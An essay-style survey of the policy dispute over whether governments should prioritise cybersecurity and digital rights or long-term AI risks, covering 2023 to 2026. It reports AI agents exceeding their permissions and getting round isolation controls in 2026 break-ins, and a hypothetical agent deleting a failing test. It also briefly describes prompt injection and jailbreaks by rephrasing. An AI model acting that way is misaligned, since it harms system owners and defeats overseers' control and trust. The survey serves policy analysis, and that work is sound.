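# Cybersecurity and Digital Rights or Long-Term AI Safety: The Dispute over Government Priorities

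## Terms and the origins of the dispute, 2023 to 2024

Governments have limited time, staff and money for artificial intelligence (AI) policy, and they hear conflicting views about which dangers are urgent. Digital-rights and security groups want lawmakers to deal first with demonstrated harm, meaning documented harm that has already occurred, such as security breaches, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. Other researchers and campaigners want lawmakers to give priority to preventing catastrophes that have not yet happened, above all the loss of human control over advanced systems. A third group wants rules that cover both. A legislature with room for only one AI bill in a session takes a position on these priorities even if it does so only by leaving some harms out of the bill.

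Policymakers who act early on AI risks may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It finds robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, and much of the dispute concerns how far a government should act on such evidence.

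### The main terms

**AI safety** means preventing harm caused by AI systems. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting at Bletchley Park described below, says the term has no universally agreed definition. It uses the term to cover physical, psychological and economic harms, whether accidental or deliberate, to anyone from one person to the whole world. In this sense, a hospital that checks a diagnostic model for errors before using it on patients is doing AI safety. Many researchers use the term more narrowly to mean preventing catastrophic harm from advanced systems, for example by testing whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A campaigner can therefore demand safe AI and attack the "AI safety" agenda without contradiction.

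**AI security** means protecting AI systems from attackers, and protecting other systems from attacks made with or by AI. A bank practises it when it stops outsiders from tricking its customer-service chatbot into revealing account details. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment on the British AI Safety Institute's change of name, notes that English speakers usually use "safety" when something might fail, as in aviation safety, and "security" when they fear an attack, as in airport security. Chinese (*ānquán*), German (*Sicherheit*) and Spanish (*seguridad*) each use one word for both, so officials negotiating a joint text on "AI safety" may have different programmes of work in mind.

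**Digital rights** are the rights to privacy, free expression, fair treatment and due process where digital technology is used. Someone has a digital-rights complaint if an algorithm rejects their loan application because of their postcode, or if the police use face recognition to identify them at a demonstration.

**Existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be an example. The usual wording of the definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and critics use it too. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a notice about a paper by academic ethicists, repeats it to object to the attention existential risk receives. The wider term **long-term risk** covers any harm expected from AI systems more capable than today's. It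 does not specify when those systems will arrive, and many of the people who worry about such harm expect them soon.

**Loss of control** is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a program that had copied itself to so many outside computers that its operators could not shut it down. Definitions of the term vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The report's assessment, based on evidence published before December 2025, was that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outside observers might detect such events, also gives a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, which depends on whether an operator can still prevent bad outcomes or restore an earlier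 safe state. The institute grades warnings from 0 to 5, and the bottom of the scale includes a chatbot getting past one of its guardrails.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, surveyed this literature and found that even writers who discuss the subject at length seldom define control. They propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the food supply, and AI well short of superintelligence could cause such losses. The choice of definition matters to legislators because loss of control is a present problem of varying severity under a broad definition but only a forecast under a narrow one.

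**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer tells an AI agent (a model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer) to make a failing software test pass, and the agent deletes the test, the agent is slightly misaligned. The programmer is still in control, though, and can undo the damage. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) states that a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might still control a system that is not aligned. Researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable misaligned system. Developers and users can also want different things, as when a model refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to.

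### Four meanings of "cybersecurity risk from AI"

The term "cybersecurity" covers at least four separate problems. All the camps in the dispute oppose hacking, but they tend to have different problems in mind when they use the term.

Security engineers are most familiar with attacks on AI systems. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read, or write prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting past safeguards has become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

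Attacks by people using AI, by contrast, can target any computer network. In one competition cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent found 77% of the security flaws in a set of real programs. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their work. The report could not determine whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

An AI agent can take unauthorised actions without a human attacker if it exceeds its permissions while carrying out a legitimate task. One example is the July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. Because agents act by themselves, people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

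Model theft means copying a developer's trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The thief can then run the model on his own machines. The likely consequences resemble those the experts describe for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify: nobody can recall the copies, the safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer cannot monitor misuse.

When digital-rights and security groups talk about security threats, they usually mean attacks on systems that hold people's data, and criminals using AI to defraud people or break into systems. People concerned with long-term risk usually mean AI agents that exceed their authority, which they see as small early cases of lost control. They also mean the theft of a dangerous model by someone with no interest in restraining it, and AI-assisted attacks that could cause a catastrophe. Governments have mostly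 focused on AI-assisted attacks. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a report, based partly on intelligence assessments, which concluded that generative AI would make hostile actors more capable and their attacks more effective.

### The letters and the editorial of 2023

The dispute over priorities is older than 2023, but that year it came to the attention of heads of government. That attention began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter's page is dated 22 March 2023, but the letter seems to have reached the public about a week later. The reply discussed below dates its publication to Tuesday 28 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, who founded the Quebec research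 institute and is one of the most cited scientists in the field, signed on 29 March.

The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Their reasons included propaganda, the automation of jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". They also called for new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks for synthetic media and a way to track "model leaks".

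To support its opening claim about profound risks, the letter cited, among other works, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March they published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They supported the call for watermarks, which they had made themselves, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide these matters. But they thought the talk of "powerful digital minds" inflated what the products could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation to compel companies to disclose training data and model designs and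 to hold them accountable for their products' output.

They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That somewhat overstates the case, since the letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, though not exploited workers or appropriated data. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have. The same article identified Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

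In May the argument moved from a pause to the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, had begun to speak publicly about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded on 15 May that experts had been warning for years about risks that were already real. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with more than 350 others, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

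In their press release, the organisers called it crucial to address the effects "already being felt across the world", but the sentence that people signed did not mention them, and critics responded to that sentence. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the next day, distinguished important problems from urgent ones. It argued that a pandemic was still going on, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change had very likely begun. It also argued that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

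Even the signatories did not all agree. Bruce Schneier, a computer-security specialist, remarked in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (1 June 2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. The catastrophe he took seriously was a security failure, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type.

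In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023), the editorial considered serious discussion of actual risks constructive, unlike "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. Huw Price, a former head of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, and Matthew Connelly, then the head of one, objected on 22 July. They saw no reason why people could not worry about both kinds of risk at once, and they pointed to links between the two. An epidemic of device addiction, they said, would weaken a society's response to every other threat.

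Their more serious objection came from risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They offered commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI. They argued that *Nature*'s editors could not know that AI meets this standard, without claiming that it fails. The rule is sound, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on a danger whose probability nobody can yet measure. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, likewise complained that the editors had dismissed the risk without engaging with it. In August, Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), published in *Time*, argued for attending to present harms and the risk of extinction together.

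### The Bletchley summit and its critics

The British government called the first global summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. It focused on **frontier AI**, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some critics already distrusted that term. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept regulators from examining existing models.

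The UK government chose two categories of risk for the meeting: misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber-attacks, and loss of control. It did not deny that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were important, but held that domestic policy and existing international work, including at the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better ways to address them, and that a meeting of about 100 people should not duplicate that work. The two-day programme, also headed *AI Safety Summit* (2023), still included one roundtable on election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality, and separate ones on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control.

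More than 100 organisations and individuals found this inadequate. The TUC, the British trade union federation, coordinated their open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023) released it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on Monday 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They described a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that sought to shape the rules. They pointed instead to people fired by an algorithm, applicants unfairly profiled for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They did not mention hacking. They asked for the communities most exposed to have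 an equal say, and they maintained that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Their objection was more about which risks to address first and who was represented than about whether future risks exist.

The text that governments agreed on 1 November gave each side something to cite. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union affirmed that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy need attention, and called all these issues "critically important". They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. However, the joint agenda at the end of the declaration deals with frontier AI. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament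 reported two steps that followed this agenda, the launch of an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and the commissioning of a scientific report led by Bengio.

Critics thought this showed where the money and staff would go. Writing for the rights group AlgorithmWatch the week after the summit, Marsh accepted in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that governments should listen to speculative warnings about national security. But he argued that the people giving those warnings already had wealthy backers, and that a government ought to act as a counterweight. He compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds spent on advocacy for rights and democracy in AI. The first figure covers a whole industry and the second a single fund, so they are not directly comparable,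 but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even after a large correction.

During 2024 the complaint shifted from summits to law. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, human-rights advocates argued that AI needs few new principles, because existing treaties already protect privacy, equal treatment and free assembly, but that enforcement was inadequate. In their judgement, the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the American executive order either lacked strong enforcement measures or exempted the most harmful uses, partly on grounds of national security.

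## The case for putting cybersecurity and digital rights first

Since 2023, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, has opposed basing AI law on the prospect of catastrophe. In a two-page guide for legislators that July, EFF (2023) rejected the idea that governments must regulate AI to avoid disaster. It argued that existing laws covered many of the harms being discussed and that targeted laws could deal with new ones. In 2026 it developed this position in four texts: an essay in February, testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in June, a post on cybersecurity rules in September and a policy framework in November. The last two followed the break-ins by AI agents that summer. EFF told the subcommittee that it gets most of its money from more than 30,000 members and less than 5% from companies. Its funding is relevant because critics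 in this dispute often suspect their opponents of speaking for the industry.

### From demonstrated risks to gaps in the law

EFF regards "AI" as too broad a category for one set of rules. In the February essay *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026), EFF's Tori Noble, Katharine Trendacosta and Kit Walsh ask lawmakers to consider what a particular tool does, which organisation is using it and in what setting. They compare AI with encryption, which criminals use to hide their activities and dissidents use to hide from governments. A rule written with only the criminals in mind will also expose the dissidents. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, drew a similar distinction in his June testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026). He said that a general-purpose model that compiles everything available about a citizen seriously threatens privacy, while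 a specialised model that looks for flaws in critical infrastructure software poses much less risk.

Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, apply this approach to frontier models. They agree that lawmakers are right to worry about security breaches at the big AI laboratories, and they ask that any new law address the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from those incidents. Responding to documented breaches gives legislators a practical check that forecasts of future capabilities do not. Investigators can establish which precaution was missing, the law can require it, and officials can later see whether breaches have become rarer.

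They then argue that the companies already had the remedies but did not use them. They read investigators' reports on the Hugging Face break-in as showing that long-established practices, such as better monitoring and stronger sandboxing, would have prevented the incident or made it less serious. Sandboxing means running a program under test in an environment isolated from outside systems. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, apply the same criticism to incidents disclosed later, including a breach of the Australian healthcare system's website. They write that companies tested frontier systems on internet-connected machines without basic precautions, and monitored the tests so poorly that they discovered most of the breaches only long afterwards.

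If this diagnosis is right, more research into AI behaviour would not have helped much, because the companies lacked enough reason to do what security engineers already recommended. The diagnosis is open to dispute. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges the need for stronger standards but also reports that the company's agents got round controls meant to isolate them.

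EFF concludes that legislators should close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security. One possible gap concerns intent, because the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who deliberately enter computers without permission. A company whose agent breaks into a server during a test can reply that nobody told the agent to do so. A court may soon have to consider how far existing law reaches. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents. A ruling against OpenAI would suggest that the gap is smaller than it looks, though if the company wins, the decision might show legislators where the gap lies.

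The European Commission also treats existing law as capable of managing the risks. In its action plan on AI and cybersecurity, summarised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*, it urges member states to implement the EU's current statutes. The Commission has a stronger basis for this position than American officials do, because the EU, unlike the United States, has a law on the security of digital products in general.

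### Secret vulnerabilities and cheap search

A vulnerability is a bug that lets an adversary crash a system, extract private data from it or secretly take control of it. Governments search for vulnerabilities because their spies want to exploit them and their security agencies want them repaired. An agency that finds one has to decide whether to tell the software's publisher or keep the flaw secret for later use, which EFF calls hoarding. Guariglia argued that AI makes disclosure decisively the better choice. Anyone who examines the code may notice the same flaw, so as AI makes searching easier and more people do it, the flaw is less likely to stay secret.

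Suppose, for illustration, that each searcher other than the agency has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, and that the searchers work independently. The probability that *n* searchers all miss it is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18% for ten searchers and 87% for a hundred. Over three years, the agency would have a 55% chance of keeping the flaw from ten searchers, but only about a 0.2% chance of keeping it from a hundred.

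AI can also make each searcher better. The table gives the chance of rediscovery within a year for a very obscure flaw, the flaw in the example, and a flaw that good tools find fairly easily.

| Each searcher's chance of finding the flaw | Ten searchers | A hundred searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Searchers who all use the same AI model are not independent and will tend to find and overlook the same flaws, so the figures in the right-hand column are too high for an average flaw. However, if an agency found a flaw by running a commercial model, other customers can run the same search, which makes the flaw a poor candidate for secrecy. If an exceptional team needed years to find a flaw, the top row is closer to the truth, and the agency has a better argument for keeping it secret. Guariglia did not offer a measured rate of rediscovery,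 and without one nobody can say how many of a government's secret flaws are of each kind.

His historical examples show that governments lose control of the flaws they hoard, which is also a reason for disclosure, but they do not show how often outsiders rediscover those flaws. He cited EternalBlue and EpMe, two hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built around flaws it had kept secret and that hostile groups later used. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in 2017, and Chinese hackers appear to have copied EpMe from the American original. In neither case does the damage seem to have come from an outsider who found the same flaw independently.

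There is better evidence that searching for flaws has become cheap. The Bloomberg Opinion editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Microsoft tool that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 on average to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The editorial also credits Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders access to a specialised model, with more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. For comparison, *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), a summary of two EFF posts from October, puts the number of entries in the US national vulnerability database since 1988 at around 400,000. The comparison is rough because not every verified flaw gets an entry.

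### The patch gap and memory-safe software

Disclosing a software flaw makes users safer only once the publisher has written a fix and they have installed it. EFF uses the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix's release and when a given user installs it. A long gap is dangerous because attackers can study the published fix to find the weakness in the old version. If a government disclosed all the flaws it had kept secret while hospitals and ministries took months to update their systems, it would be telling attackers about flaws they could still exploit.

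In his testimony, Guariglia asked the government to pay for unglamorous work on its own and other critical systems: updating them all promptly, keeping accurate inventories of what it runs, retiring software that nobody maintains and reducing the number of points at which an attacker can get in. He conceded that some systems cannot be patched. Bloomberg Opinion reports a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and says many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

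Faster patching also carries risks. In November 2026 a series of outages affected banks, government bodies and other services in the United States. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes those at banks and the NSA to a rapid succession of patches for flaws that AI had discovered. An update can break the system it is meant to protect, so careful administrators test updates first, which delays the fix. Defenders do not have to treat every flaw as an emergency, though. A Google report cited in the Bloomberg editorial found that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities found in the first half of the year. The true share may be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, but the figure suggests that choosing the right flaws to fix first matters as much as speed.

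Much of this code belongs to open-source projects with few paid staff. In the October posts, EFF argued that companies relying on such projects should contribute money and people to their upkeep. In one of those posts, *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, Quintin and McKinney (2026) assume that any software people use has a security flaw somewhere, and that the likelihood grows with the software's complexity. If so, the work of finding and patching flaws never ends, and it makes sense to write software with fewer flaws to begin with.

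EFF therefore wants public investment in memory-safe software for critical systems. In the older languages C and C++, if a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message, the message can overflow the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can use the overflow to insert commands. Memory-safe languages such as Rust detect or prevent such mistakes automatically. Guariglia testified that a lack of memory safety causes at least 65% of software vulnerabilities. His source is a 2020 blog post about the security of C and C++, so it is safer to apply the figure to large programs in those languages than to all software.

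Even on that narrower reading, rewriting software in a memory-safe language could remove many flaws, but it would take a long time. If 65 of every 100 flaws in a system come from memory errors, rewriting the whole system removes up to 65. Rewriting a fifth of it removes about 13 if the flaws are evenly spread, or more if engineers begin with the most exposed parts. The remaining flaws include weak passwords, excessive permissions and errors in a program's logic. An AI agent with a valid password can enter a system written in any language.

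### Limits on AI-assisted surveillance

The rights programme starts from the argument that surveillance has become easier. Guariglia told the subcommittee that before everyone carried a smartphone, people had much of their privacy because following one person took many hours of work, and nobody could go back and collect their past movements. Data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information, now sell such records in bulk, and AI can analyse them. Guariglia gave the example of a language model that infers a person's connection to a mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, their activity on its social media posts, and their phone's location during services. Each piece of data may seem harmless, but an agency can combine them without a judge first finding probable cause.

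His other worry was oversight. Officials who are short of time may approve a system's conclusions without checking them, and secrecy makes errors harder to discover. When an agency uses a company's model for intelligence work, both state and commercial secrecy apply. Someone wrongly flagged may never learn that a model was involved, and independent auditors cannot examine the training data or the decision. EFF's February essay, which deals with civilian decisions, argues that AI should never be part of a decision to arrest or deport someone, to place a child in foster care or to deny a person important public benefits, because models trained on biased records reproduce the bias. It does not accept that putting a human official in the decision chain solves the problem.

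EFF wants Congress to make two immediate changes to surveillance law. One is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying digital data about individuals that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it had not become law when Guariglia testified. He considered the bill more urgent because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had created a marketplace where intelligence agencies can buy personal information from data brokers.

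The other change is a reform of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA compels companies to hand over digital communications. The programme targets foreigners abroad but also collects the messages of an unknown number of Americans, and the FBI has searched the collected data for at least several thousand of them without a warrant. EFF also wants a law on classified information that would make it harder for the executive to hide its use of AI from Congress. It wants newly found vulnerabilities to be published more widely, so that companies can fix their systems before an attack.

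Neither surveillance measure mentions AI models. This follows from EFF's method, since a limit on buying location data applies whether an analyst uses a spreadsheet or the most capable model. For the same reason, EFF argues on its general page about AI for a comprehensive privacy law covering all corporate use of personal data. Such laws would not become obsolete when the next model appears. They would also help with security by reducing the number of records collected, which would leave fewer for thieves to steal.

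Privacy and security also overlap in consumer products. At a February 2026 conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026), Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal warned about AI agents that have access to a user's entire file system and online accounts. Encryption protects a message in transit between two phones, but not from a program that can read the screen or files on either phone.

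EFF opposes giving the government control over which models exist. In his testimony, Guariglia opposed any requirement that companies ask permission before releasing a model, and called limits on releases "neither appropriate nor necessary". He also reminded the subcommittee that the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. This gives a civil-liberties group a strong reason to distrust licensing, because the government would be judging the safety of models it has its own plans for using. EFF has also opposed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, and in a letter it described a broad moratorium on such laws as a favour to a few rich companies.

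### Security professionals with similar views

Many people who work in computer security share EFF's emphasis on known remedies, though not always its dislike of mandates or of limits on access. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official who now works for a venture-capital firm that invests in security companies, wants the law to reward basic precautions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), he proposes a "safe harbor" under which companies would be liable for harm caused by their software unless they had taken specified steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source component. He thinks full liability for every error would end software development. His scheme addresses the problem EFF identified, that companies know what to do but have too little reason to do it.

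Experts convened by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, they accept that restricting access to the most advanced models may give defenders more time. In the long run, they expect security to depend more on resilient systems than on such limits, because the capabilities will spread around the world anyway. These conclusions support EFF's spending priorities, but EFF's testimony denies that temporary restrictions would help in this way.

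Some security executives are sceptical of the laboratories' proposals. Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce a limit on models above a danger threshold without a reliable way to measure the danger. This is a serious practical problem for any such limit, but Desai and the other executives quoted there sell security products or services and would gain from policies that put more money into defence.

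Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, makes a related argument about where oversight should take place. When the White House announced in May 2026 that it would test frontier models before release, the institute's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) welcomed government oversight as overdue but objected to relying on laboratory tests of a few "frontier" models. It called for checks throughout development and deployment. Although a test before release can reveal that a model will explain how to attack a power station, it cannot show what a housing authority will do with the model two years later.

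Security specialists disagree about whether the established remedies are enough. The National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape* describes an open letter in which AI developers, security companies and banks ask organisations to recognise that existing practices "may no longer be sufficient". Yet many of the letter's recommendations are familiar, including strong authentication, layers of defence and giving each user only the access they need. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who took part in the same discussion as Knake, said that companies have long built safeguards against errors and intrusions inside their own systems, but an outsider can now try to trick the AI running there into doing harm. EFF's programme is least complete on this kind of attack, because publishers cannot fix a model's susceptibility to manipulation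 with an ordinary patch.

### Harms that a demonstrated-risk rule could miss

A rule that limits new laws to demonstrated risks, read literally, excludes every harm that has not yet occurred, such as a biological attack carried out with substantial help from an AI model. Secure computers would do little to prevent such an attack if the attacker got advice from a publicly available model. Guariglia's argument that the government can manage AI's new security risks by securing its own information systems does not apply to this case or to private hospitals and power companies.

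The rule also ties the timing of legislation to the first disaster. Suppose a legislature needs two years to respond to a new kind of harm. If the harm is a wave of data thefts, the public suffers two years of thefts that a faster law might have prevented, and then gets some protection. But if it is an epidemic or a system that nobody can shut down, a law passed two years later may be useless. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal modelled on controls over nuclear materials and pathogens, therefore insists that the United States cannot wait until Americans are harmed.

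Other harms may have gone undocumented. According to EFF, developers overlooked most of their agents' break-ins for a long time. Reporting rules can make this worse if they require visible damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) examines the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch finds that only the last of these plausibly fits the Hugging Face break-in, and concludes that companies had to report that incident but might not have to report future ones. If an agent escaped from a test without damaging anything, the escape might never appear in the official record, although it would be useful evidence about the next one. A government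 that wants to legislate on demonstrated risks therefore needs a reporting law that covers near misses.

EFF also considers harms that have not happened yet. In its February essay, it recommends thinking ahead about negative uses as a way to spot risks. It argues against hoarding partly by predicting that rediscovery will become more common, and against AI-assisted surveillance partly because of what the American government could do with data it already holds. But in each case it can point to something that has already happened, such as a stolen hacking tool, surveillance of dissidents in China or police platforms in the United States that merge hundreds of sources. A fairer version of its rule would let lawmakers act on a future harm once people have seen the mechanism behind it at work.

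That version would allow a law on escaped agents before one caused a catastrophe, and a law on bulk data purchases before an abuse became public. It would still rule out laws on dangers known only from models and laboratory studies. People would also disagree about what the break-ins of 2026 demonstrated, since EFF sees a failure of routine security and others see an early loss of control. EFF holds to some such limit because a forecast can justify almost any power. An official who may block a model because of what it might do can block nearly any model, and the people affected have no record of harm to test the decision against.

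## The case that extinction warnings misdirect policy

EFF objects to laws based on forecasts of catastrophe. Other critics also object to the forecasts themselves, because they think warnings of human extinction lead governments to neglect more likely dangers. Rights organisations and critics of corporate power argue that the warnings obscure political choices and benefit the companies that build AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think the warnings do harm, mainly because they think the warnings are wrong about how AI causes damage.

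### Assumptions, probabilities and rights

AlgorithmWatch, the rights group that published Marsh's criticism of the Bletchley summit, later explained its objections in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI poses long-term risks and that today's most capable models urgently need governance. They object to the attention given to both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, and superintelligence, which would surpass people at most mental tasks.

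Müller and Spielkamp argue that speculation about AGI tends to turn into a premise. People first assume that AGI has some probability of arriving, then make plans that take its arrival for granted and leave governments to decide only how to prepare. Müller and Spielkamp want governments to treat building AGI as something they can promote or avoid, like any other policy outcome. They quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who describe a "tempting plan" to align a superintelligent system and then rely on it to solve other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some challenges will arise before such a system can help. A government that delayed its energy policy because it expected AI to deliver fusion power would be in trouble if fusion came late. Even if AI did deliver fusion, that would not help a town whose water the data centres had used up.

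The charge of determinism fits executives who call AGI an engineering problem better than people who want to stop it. In a note, Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a pessimistic form of the same determinism. But Yudkowsky demanded a shutdown of AI development in that article, which makes sense only if governments can prevent AGI.

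Müller and Spielkamp also accuse longtermists and effective altruists of false precision. Longtermists hold that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions, while effective altruists try to work out, from evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. Both often use expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a government can either save a million people now or slightly reduce the chance of extinction, and that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk has the higher expected value if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million (10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10⁻⁸). A reduction of one in ten million would therefore favor reducing the risk, and a reduction of one in a billion would favor saving the million people now, but nobody has data that could distinguish between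 these two figures.

Expected-value calculations work best with frequencies observed over many trials, such as coin tosses. The probabilities in the AGI debate are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp cite an article in which Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that extinction by AI has no "reference class", or set of comparable past events from which to calculate a rate.

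The objection is strong against arguments that depend on trillions of future people, but many recent warnings do not. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger's figure is a judgement and may be far too high, but under Price and Connelly's rule a government would need reason to think the risk is tiny before ignoring it.

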